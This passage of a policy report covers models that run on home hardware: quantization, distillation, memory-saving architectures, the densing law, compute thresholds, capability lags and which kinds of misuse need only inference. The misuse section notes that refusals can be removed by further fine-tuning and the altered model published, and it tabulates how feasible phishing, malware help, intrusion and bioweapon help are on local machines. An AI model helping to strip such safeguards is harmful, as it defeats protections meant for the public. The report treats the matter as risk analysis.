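Even 4-bit quantization lowers models' scores on long documents. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,700 examples, some of which required finding a few items hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of text. Averaged over all tasks, the 8-bit methods lost less than a point. The 4-bit methods lost 1.8 points (AWQ), 2.7 (GPTQ) and 6.9 (BNB-nf4, which uses no sample text and is the default in some popular software). On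 the hidden-item tests, the losses grew with the length of the text, reaching an average of 23% at 128,000 tokens with the worst method, and were often larger in languages other than English.

The same compression can also affect two similar models very differently. With BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on one of the hidden-item tests, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. A person who downloads a 4-bit copy therefore can't judge its quality from tests of another model, and a short conversation is unlikely to reveal any loss. Agents are more likely to be affected because they work from long files and notes.

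All three studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, none of which had the mixed attention layers of Qwen3.8-27B. Their general findings are probably the most reliable ones for newer models: quantizing to 8 bits barely reduces performance, 4 bits reduces it only a little on short tasks, and 3 bits is risky for small models.

### Learning from a larger model

Quantization shrinks the file of a finished model. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

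In ordinary training, the text shows only which token came next. A teacher gives a probability for every token that could come next, which is much more information. In the original form of distillation, the student tries to match those probabilities. Its loss at each position in the text is

loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × ln p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.887. The lowest possible value is 0.802, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights to close that gap.

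This method requires the teacher's full probabilities and normally a shared vocabulary, so in practice the developer needs the teacher's weights. In a simpler method, the teacher answers a large set of questions, and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text. Anyone who can put questions to the teacher can collect these answers, including customers of a hosted model.

DeepSeek used the simpler method in January 2025. Its teacher was R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The company collected about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and kept only solutions that reached the correct answer. It then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the examples.

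DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. For more than 10,000 training steps, the model attempted mathematics, programming and science problems, and the training program rewarded correct answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
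|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, including by more than 25 points on AIME, where it came within about 7 points of its teacher with a twentieth of the parameters. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was much larger but not a reasoning model.

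DeepSeek did not give the two methods equal computing power, but this probably makes the result stronger, since more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning should take far more computation than fine-tuning on 800,000 ready-made answers. The larger omission is the computation used to train the teacher model, R1, since the student needed so little only because R1 already existed. One training run also does not show that reinforcement learning always fails on small models. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek reported that applying it to the distilled models improved them further.

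A student may need far fewer examples than DeepSeek used. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B base model on R1's answers to 920 past AIME problems, and this beat applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. With so few examples, the student probably learned a way of working through problems that its existing knowledge could already support, rather than much new mathematics. The company providing the teacher model would also find it hard to pick out 920 requests among millions.

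*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter article on Alibaba's August 2026 models, calls Qwen3.8-27B a "distilled descendant" of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba had not published a technical report on the larger model by then, so it is unclear how much of the small model's ability came from the large one.

### Architectures that save memory

Much of Qwen3.8-27B's suitability for home machines comes from its attention layers. To process a new token, a full attention layer computes a query, compares it with the saved key of every earlier token, and takes most from the values whose keys match best. A linear attention layer replaces the growing lists of keys and values with a single matrix S of fixed size. For each token, it adds the product of the value v and the key k to the matrix, and it multiplies the matrix by the query q to read something back:

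S ← S + v kᵀ
output = S q

If the query resembles an earlier key, the output resembles the value that went in with it. After many tokens, however, the entries overlap and blur together. Alibaba's recent models reduce this with a variant called the Gated Delta Network. Qwen3.5 combines it with full attention, and Qwen3.8-Max closely follows that design, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The variant's update is

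S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The factor α, between 0 and 1, scales down the old contents. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the matrix currently returns for that key. The layer therefore replaces an old entry instead of adding a new one to it, and β sets how complete the replacement is. The model recomputes α and β for each token.

A fixed-size matrix cannot preserve every detail of a long text, such as a phone number mentioned once, 100,000 tokens earlier. Alibaba therefore kept full attention in 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers and made the other 48 linear. If all 64 used full attention with the same dimensions, a conversation of the standard maximum length would need about 69 GB of attention state instead of 17 GB, and no gaming card could hold 69 GB even with the weights stored elsewhere.

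Looped transformers save memory on the weights themselves. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, and each layer has its own weights. A looped one, such as Inkling 2 Mini from November 2026, passes the token through the same layers several times. A looped model with 8 billion weights that used all its layers four times would do as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. At 4 bits, the looped model's file would be only about 4 GB, small enough for a phone.

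Looping saves no time, however. The weights are usually too large to stay in the chip's internal memory, so the computer has to read them again on every pass. The hypothetical model would read about 16 GB per token, so a phone with a bandwidth of 77 GB a second could generate at most about 5 tokens a second. A looped model therefore suits a device with little memory if the user can wait. Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, save reading time but not memory.

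### The densing law

Better training and better architectures should both show up as more capability per parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, set out to measure this. They define a model's density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same benchmark score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 12/4, or 3.

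To build the reference series, the researchers trained six sizes of small model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted one curve relating size and training data to the error in predicting correct answers. A second curve, fitted with the help of larger finished models, related that error to benchmark scores. Running both curves backwards turns any score into an effective size, on the assumption that the reference model trained on a trillion tokens. They did this for 29 open base models, meaning models before any fine-tuning for conversation, on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date fitted

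ln(highest density) = A × t + B

with t in days and A about 0.0073, which means a doubling every 95 days. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, for instance, roughly matched Mistral-7B four months later with 35% of the parameters. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes the version published in November 2025, which covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score would fall about elevenfold in a year.

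There are good reasons to think this exaggerates the progress. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers train their models on material resembling the benchmarks, which inflates the scores. The reference models are also tiny, so the effective size of a larger model is an extrapolation. In a 2026 forum post, two researchers signing as Benjamin and Lawrence call the result "very suspect" for this and other reasons. They also ask whether developers are simply spending more computing power on small models, and to a considerable extent they are. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data. The law therefore doesn't show that the training compute needed for a given ability is falling elevenfold a year. A developer can get the same ability from a smaller model by training it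 for longer, but a threshold on training compute would count the extra operations.

Efficiency has improved much more slowly when measured by the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked that cost from April 2024 to late 2025. They looked at open-weight models, where competition keeps prices near the cost of the hardware, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. This measure includes every token a model writes, so a small model that has to reason at great length looks less efficient than it does under the densing law. For a home user, who has to wait for those tokens, the threefold figure is probably the better guide to efficiency, and the densing law the better guide to what will fit in memory.

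The densing law also fails for factual recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known institution opened or the field of a rarely cited computer scientist. A model cannot work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. If the densing law applied, accuracy at a fixed model size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted factual knowledge better than the active parameter count.

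Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the analysis and found serious faults in the study. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and Li's estimates of the size of closed models, which had attracted the most attention, did not hold up under small corrections. But the finding that recall had not improved held in every variation they tried. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover obscure facts, so Li's result shows a limit of the law rather than refuting it.

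Local models are therefore likely to improve faster at reasoning than at recalling facts. Li cites earlier research estimating that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would have room for about 7 to 13 GB of facts, no matter when it was trained. Users can partly compensate for this limit by giving the model documents to read.

### Whose training compute counts

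A distilled model gets some of its ability from the computation used to train its teacher. Whether a compute threshold covers the distilled model depends on which operations the law counts. The table estimates these operations for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, using the rule of six operations per weight per token for training and two for inference. The estimates assume that the Qwen base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba has stated, that R1's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, a deliberately high figure, and that DeepSeek trained the student on them twice.

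| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning it on R1's answers | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Writing those answers with R1 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The fine-tuning that improved reasoning so much used less than a thousandth of the operations used to train the base model. Generating the answers took even fewer, and the number would still have been tiny compared with the base model's training if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for each one it kept.

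Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, partly addresses this. It counts computation intended to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". A teacher's answers are synthetic data, so the operations used to generate them count towards the student's total. The recital does not mention the operations that trained the teacher. If those don't count, the European total for DeepSeek's student is the sum of the first three rows, about 3.5 × 10²⁴, roughly a third of the 10²⁵ threshold.

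The answer makes no difference here, because all four rows together come to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. R1's own reasoning training would have had to use nearly as much computation as all of V3's training to push the total over it. The answer would matter if the teacher were a frontier model. If the teacher had taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the same student would still be at a third of the threshold under the narrow reading, but at about fifty times the threshold under a rule that counted the teacher's training.

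Counting all of the teacher's training computation toward the student's total would also create problems. A developer who fine-tuned a model on 920 of the teacher's answers would have to add as much as one who used 800,000. In principle, the same would apply to anyone whose training data included web pages written by a chatbot. Outside developers often can't find out this amount, because many companies don't publish how much computation their models took. A rule could instead apply only above a certain number of teacher-written tokens, but the 920-example result suggests that any such limit would either miss effective distillation or cover a lot of ordinary fine-tuning.

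The European rule on modified models doesn't cover DeepSeek's fine-tuning either, because the rule requires a third of the original training compute and the fine-tuning used about 0.1%. Quantization with GPTQ or AWQ uses even less. The American state laws also don't count the compute used to train the teacher model, now that New York has dropped its clause on distilled models.

Most distilled models that fit on consumer hardware fall below the European compute threshold when only their own training is counted. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities, but only after someone has tested the model and found them.

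## How capable locally runnable models have become since 2023

In October 2023, Mistral 7B was one of the better models that a gaming graphics card could run. It scored 18% on a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing gives 25%. By July 2025, a model that fits on one gaming card scored 74% on the same test, nearly matching the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had reached seven months earlier. The lag, meaning the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a local model reaching it, depends a great deal on the kind of task being tested.

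### Models that fit on one gaming card

The research group Epoch AI published the most systematic estimate of the lag in August 2025. It began by working out how large a model the best gaming card of each generation could hold. It assumed 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for the software. For the RTX 4090, with 22.4 GiB of usable memory, the sum was

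13.6 GiB of weights + 6.6 GiB of attention state + 2 GiB = 22.2 GiB

which allows about 27 billion parameters. For the newer RTX 5090, the limit was about 40 billion.

These limits are rough. Epoch points out that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the attention state to 15 GiB and leave an RTX 5090 with room for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer architectures need far less attention state. For example, Qwen3.8-27B uses about half a gigabyte for 8,000 tokens.

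Epoch then looked for the strongest open models below the limit, using the Open LLM Leaderboard (which closed in February 2025) and data from Artificial Analysis. It compared them with frontier models on four measures: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; and LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For each measure, Epoch fitted one straight line to the successive record scores of frontier models and another to those of local models, then calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

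| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the index at that time included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena, the only measure based on human judgement, gave a much longer lag, but it was shrinking because local models were gaining about 125 rating points a year and frontier models about 80.

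Epoch's GPQA Diamond data show how uneven the progress was. The table compares each of some of the best local models with the first frontier model in the data that scored at least as high.

| Local model | Released | Score | Frontier model | Released | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Medium | April 2024 | 33% | Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% | 9 months |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 36% | GPT-4 Preview | November 2023 | 42% | 8 months |
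| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 57.5% | o1-mini | September 2024 | 60% | 3 months |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 62% | o1-mini (high effort) | September 2024 | 62% | 4 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74% | o1 | December 2024 | 75% | 7 months |

A lag of a few months can still leave a wide gap in scores. When the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had just scored 87%.

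Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its own data offer some support for this. Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, far above the 31% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its LM Arena rating was lower, at 1,258 to GPT-4's 1,275. The mismatch doesn't prove that Microsoft tuned the model to the test, since people voting on everyday answers care about many things that a science exam doesn't cover, but the exam score alone would have given a very flattering picture of Phi 4.

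### The same model at 52 and at 20

GPQA Diamond can no longer measure how far local models trail the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September 2026 because it was saturated, meaning the leading models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* also lists MMLU-Pro as retired.

Artificial Analysis still publishes the index but keeps replacing its tests with harder ones, so scores are comparable only within the same version. In Epoch's 2025 data, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the version then in use. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1. Because the versions differ, these similar scores don't mean that local models made no progress in a year.

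On version 4.1.1, the model's score of 52 equalled that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted model from OpenAI, as Willison noted at the time. It was one point below the scores of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). The model fits on a gaming card, while those two are 28 and 63 times its size.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October, and Qwen3.8-27B now scores 20.

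| Model | Score on version 5 | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Hosted only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | Hosted only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | Hosted only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Hosted only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Weights promised, not released at launch |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | Hosted only |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | 32 | Open weights |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | Open weights, runs on one gaming card |

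Qwen's score comes from a later revision, 5.0.2, which updated some of the tests, while the other scores are from the launch. The 38-point gap between Qwen and the leader is therefore approximate, but a small revision could not account for most of it.

Some of the gap is due to timing, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out after Qwen3.8-27B. But the models Qwen tied with in August were already far from the frontier on harder tests. On version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced in early September, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36, while the two leaders scored 53.

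The content of the index has also changed in ways that probably hurt small models. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private questions or answers, which are hard to tune a model to, from 20% of the total in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5. Version 5's published weights also give 60% to tests in which the model works as an agent, for example by repairing real software or completing a research task through a computer's command line.

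Several of these tests give credit for a task only if the model gets everything right, which magnifies small differences in reliability. If a task has 20 independent checks, a model that passes each check 99% of the time will complete 82% of such tasks, while one that passes each check 95% of the time will complete 36%. A model can therefore do most of the work correctly and still score low on version 5. For someone who checks the output and fixes the mistakes, the practical difference between Qwen3.8-27B and the leaders may be smaller than their scores of 20 and 58 suggest.

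The change of tests affected large open-weight models as well. The best of them was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis. This shows that near-parity on one set of tests can disappear on another, though the gap didn't necessarily quadruple, because a point is not worth the same on both versions. The August result supports the narrower claim that a 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as much larger open-weight ones on many short, well-defined problems.

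### A million single questions

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 local models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on just over a million ordinary questions. It reported that local models could successfully answer 88.7% of them.

About half of the questions were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT. Another 500,000 were reasoning problems from a research dataset, and the remaining 38,500 came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, an exam covering 285 graduate-level disciplines. Every question was single-turn, meaning the model received one message and gave one answer.

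For the reasoning and exam questions, an answer counted as a success if it agreed with the reference answer. The ChatGPT prompts had no reference answers, so another language model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, and a win or a tie counted as a success. Qwen3-235B was a leading open-weight model in 2025 but weaker than the best hosted models, so succeeding on these prompts was easier than matching the best hosted models would have been. A language model used as a judge may also accept a fluent answer that contains a factual mistake.

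The 88.7% figure counts a question as answered if at least one of the models got it right, so it is not the success rate of any single model a person could download. To match it, a user would need to have all the models installed and know in advance which one to ask. This way of counting produces high figures almost automatically on multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro offers ten options, so 20 models guessing independently at random would together get 88% of the questions right. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this effect when they explain why the best answers from their local models beat the best answers from three frontier models on the reasoning and exam questions.

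Individual models did considerably worse:

| Model | Questions answered successfully |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |

These averages seem to give the four sets of questions equal weight, although the two exams make up less than 4% of the questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 88.9% of the chat prompts, 64.9% of the reasoning problems, 80.4% of MMLU-Pro and 51.5% of SuperGPQA, which average 71.4%. Weighting by the number of questions would raise its success rate to about 76%. Results also varied widely by subject. Even with the best local model chosen for each question, coverage was 60% in architecture and engineering but above 93% in creative fields and the humanities.

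Saad-Falcon and colleagues also compared the best local model of each year. The success rate rose from 23.2% for Mixtral-8x7B in 2023 to 48.7% for Llama-3.1-8B in 2024 and 71.3% for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Part of this rise comes from home computers with more memory. Mixtral fits in 24 GB at 4 bits, but gpt-oss-120b needs far more, such as a 128 GB Mac. In a fairer comparison, between two models of the same size, the success rate rose by about 9 points from Llama-3.1-8B in 2024 to Qwen3-8B in 2025. The 2023 figure may also be too low, because the paper lists Mixtral without the "Instruct" label that it gives Llama. If the researchers tested the version not yet trained for conversation, its answers would have been worse than those users got at the time.

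Single-turn questions leave out much of what people now do with AI, because the model never has to keep track of a long conversation, recover from its own earlier mistake, or decide which file to open next. The researchers chose single-turn questions because they form a large part of chatbot use. They also ran a smaller test on two agent benchmarks and report that the same general patterns held, but the 88.7% figure does not cover agent tasks.

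### Phones

Qwen3-4B, one of the models in *Intelligence per Watt*, takes up a little over 2 GB at 4 bits and is about the largest model a phone can run. Its success rate of 49.6% was slightly higher than that of Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice as large and came out the year before, and more than double that of Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters.

The Chinese company Tencent released another model of this size, Hunyuan-4B, in August 2025. In Epoch AI's data it scored 61.1% on GPQA Diamond, between o1-mini's two scores. OpenAI had released o1-mini, a hosted reasoning model, 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scored only 51.9%, against 74% for o1-mini. The first frontier model in the data to score at least 51.9% on MMLU-Pro was Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, which puts the lag at 17 months. Tencent may have tuned Hunyuan-4B to questions like those in GPQA Diamond. Another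 possible explanation is that a 4-billion-parameter model can learn to reason through a science problem but is too small to store the range of knowledge that MMLU-Pro covers.

Scores like these usually come from tests with no time limit. On a phone, a model of this size would take at least four minutes to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and probably longer as the phone heated up.

Developers are still releasing models for phones. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists an evaluation of MiniCPM5-2B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, in September 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, its 2 billion parameters would take up about 1 GB, which almost any recent phone could hold. For now, the evidence supports using a phone model for simple questions, summaries and short texts. About half of the questions in *Intelligence per Watt* were too hard for Qwen3-4B.

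### Recalling facts

In Li's test of obscure facts, described in the previous section, models of a given size had hardly improved at recall. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Saad-Falcon and colleagues that local models can handle most tasks that involve recalling knowledge. The results probably differ because the questions do. MMLU-Pro gives the model ten possible answers, so it only has to recognise the right one, and many textbooks cover its subjects. Li's questions required the model to produce a fact that few web pages mention.

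Small models are therefore at a disadvantage on any test of open-ended recall. Such questions account for about 15% of the weight in version 5 of the index, and they are hard even for the leading models. Artificial Analysis reports that on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively.

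Letting the model search the web or read documents helps, but it turns a recall problem into a multi-step task, and small models have the most trouble with longer tasks.

### Long agent tasks

Open-weight models of every size trail the frontier on long tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the tests in version 5, consists of 70 research tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of them, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model, completed 13%. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%. The gap was much smaller in software work. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model on that test too, so no local model is likely to have done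 better.

People who use these models at work report that repetition is a common failure. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes how the company Funnel randomly assigned tasks for its internal data agent to either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM responded more than twice as fast at each step, but it used tools 19 times per task on average, against 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer overall. In one run it sent the same database query 254 times, although the query worked each time. In one case of repetition, the tool never showed more than the first 20 rows, and the model kept trying to get the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not part of the randomised comparison, used tools about twice as heavily as GLM.

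The article attributes much of the problem to Funnel's own software. Some of the instructions mentioned database tables that did not exist, and nothing stopped a model from repeating itself. Opus could work around most of these faults. A weaker model depends more on the program around it (often called the harness), so a better harness can improve its performance a lot without any change to the weights.

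In *Qwen3.8-27B × Hermes Agent で調査エージェントを作る*, the Japanese hobbyist moguca (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B on a home computer with an RTX 3090 to research a topic on the web. The first attempt took 1 hour and 48 minutes. The agent had been loading whole web pages into the conversation, so moguca made it save the pages as files and search them for the relevant lines. This cut the attention state to a twenty-fourth of its former size, and the same task then took 1 hour and 5 minutes. This is a single case, but it suggests that a model's benchmark score at release may understate what users can do with the same model file a few months later.

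Locally run models still need supervision. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes using Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters in a small software business for several months. The professional graphics card he bought for them paid for itself within two or three months. But he could not trust the models to work unsupervised because they got stuck in loops and made things up, especially when he compressed them enough to fit a consumer card. He wrote in June 2026, before Qwen3.8-27B came out, but Funnel's experience suggests that the problem remains, at least in part, with the newer model.

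### Time per task

Local models also need a lot of time to reach their best scores. Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8-27B at four settings that control how long it reasons before answering, and measured the times on hosted copies of the model.

| Setting | Score on version 5.0.2 | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Very high effort | 20 | 28.8 |
| Medium effort | 18 | 23.3 |
| Low effort | 16 | 19.7 |
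| No reasoning | 10 | 13.3 |

Reasoning accounts for half of the model's score but more than doubles the time it takes. At its highest setting, the model takes almost twice the 15.6-minute median for comparable models. A small model can reach the same score of 20 in less time. Inkling 2 Mini, the looped model mentioned earlier, does so in 14.3 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*.

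NVIDIA reports that an RTX 5090 runs a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B at 131 tokens a second with the model's built-in drafting layers turned on. At that speed, the roughly 110,000 tokens of an average index task would take about 14 minutes, half as long as on a typical hosted service. An RTX Spark laptop took 18.7 minutes to finish a different set of agent tasks, which Artificial Analysis designed for local machines.

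Hosted frontier models are often better value. Through a hosted service, Qwen3.8-27B costs $3.53 per index task. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scored 55 at the launch of version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 at its lowest effort setting, where it scored 35. Someone who already owns a gaming PC pays only for electricity, but someone who mainly wants good results has little reason to buy a machine for running local models. The remaining reasons to run a model at home are mostly privacy, independence from a provider and freedom to use it in ways a provider would refuse.

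### Open-weight models of any size

Discussions of how quickly open models catch up often cite a shorter lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months. It measured this on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks so that models from different periods can be compared. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

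This figure covers models of any size, and most of the leading ones, such as recent GLM and Kimi models, are far too large for a home computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 points in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

The same data include a model that does fit on a gaming card, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, had scored slightly higher, at 147.3. That ten-month lag is within the range of 6 to 12 months that Epoch found for home-size models in 2025, and it is more than twice the average for open-weight models in general. However, this is only one model, and the confidence interval for its score is wide, from 141.0 to 151.4.

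Neither lag is good evidence of how well models handle long agent tasks. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best models with released weights were 26 points behind the leader in October 2026 and scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A general score is also a poor substitute for direct tests of dangerous skills such as hacking or biology.

For regulators, the two lags correspond to different kinds of access. About four months after a frontier model reaches a score on a general benchmark, anyone who can rent enough servers can run an open-weight model that matches it. Several months later, a private computer with one gaming graphics card can run a model that matches it too. In the meantime, most people who want to use the larger open-weight model depend on a hosting company or cloud provider.

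## Which kinds of misuse need only inference

Almost all recorded misuse of language models is inference, which means running a finished model. A fraudster who asks for a phishing email (a message that tricks people into handing over passwords or money) is doing this whether the model runs in OpenAI's data centre or on a laptop. Because nearly all misuse has this in common, a more useful question for regulators is how much of a crime could be carried out with a home computer. A home computer could supply nearly everything needed for a fraudulent email, but much less of what is needed to attack hundreds of company networks at once.

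### The record up to early 2024

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024) collected 191 cases that news outlets, blogs and social media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used abilities that the tools offered to everyone, such as imitating a voice or writing an article. The rest were attacks on AI systems themselves, mostly demonstrations by researchers. Repurposing an existing model, for instance by training it further on new material, accounts for only 2 of the 249 entries in the study's breakdown by goal, so offenders hardly ever seem to have needed to do any model training themselves.

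The most common goals were manipulating public opinion (27% of entries), making money from products such as mass-produced books (21%) and fraud (18%). Cyberattacks made up about 1%, and the breakdown does not list biological weapons. Much of this misuse did not involve language models. In a separate breakdown by medium, 78 of 258 entries were text, and the rest were images, audio and video.

These figures are out of date. The count ends before attackers began to use agents on any scale, so its 1% figure for cyberattacks is no guide to 2026. News reports are also more likely to cover misuse that journalists can see, such as a fake recording of a politician, than scam emails written by a model, which look like any other scam emails.

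### Three tests

A home computer is enough for a misuse that needs no large training run, provided that a good enough model fits on the machine and one machine can produce the output fast enough.

Almost no misuse requires offenders to train a new model, because developers have already paid to train models in the skills offenders want, such as fluent writing and programming. Some offenders also want a model without the refusals that developers build in. Removing refusals can take some further training, but one person can do it and publish the altered file for everyone else. Fine-tuning a small model doesn't need a data centre. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model of 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A gaming card that sustained 5 × 10¹³ operations a second would finish in under three hours.

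How capable the model has to be depends on how much its mistakes would hurt the person misusing it. A fraudster who sends a thousand emails loses little if fifty are clumsy, but an intruder inside a company network has to get many steps right in a row, and one bad command can set off an alarm. Local models come close to frontier models on short questions but trail far behind on long agent tasks, so they are much better suited to email fraud than to network intrusion.

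A single RTX 5090 running Qwen3.8-27B can write 89 million tokens a day, enough for about 330,000 emails of 200 words each. Agents use up that capacity far faster, and the card has room for only about two long tasks at a time.

| Misuse | Does it need new training? | Does a good enough model fit at home? | Does it need more than one machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraud text | No | Yes | No |
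| Impersonation | Not for text; sometimes a little for a voice or face | Yes for text and recorded clips; uncertain for live video | No, for one victim at a time |
| Political persuasion | No | Yes for posts and articles; uncertain for long conversations | No for writing; perhaps for very large networks of chatting accounts |
| Malware help | No | Yes for routine code; uncertain for finding new flaws | No |
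| Autonomous intrusion | No | Uncertain; attackers mostly use larger models | No for one target; yes for hundreds at once |
| Help with biological weapons | Not for answering questions | Uncertain | No |

### Fraud, impersonation and propaganda

Fraud text passes all three tests easily. Even a model that fits on a phone can write a plausible short email. The sender will have more trouble getting addresses, accounts that spam filters won't block and a way to collect the money. Criminals do want help with the writing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that almost every notable AI tool advertised on the English- and Russian-language underground forums it examined was marketed as supporting phishing.

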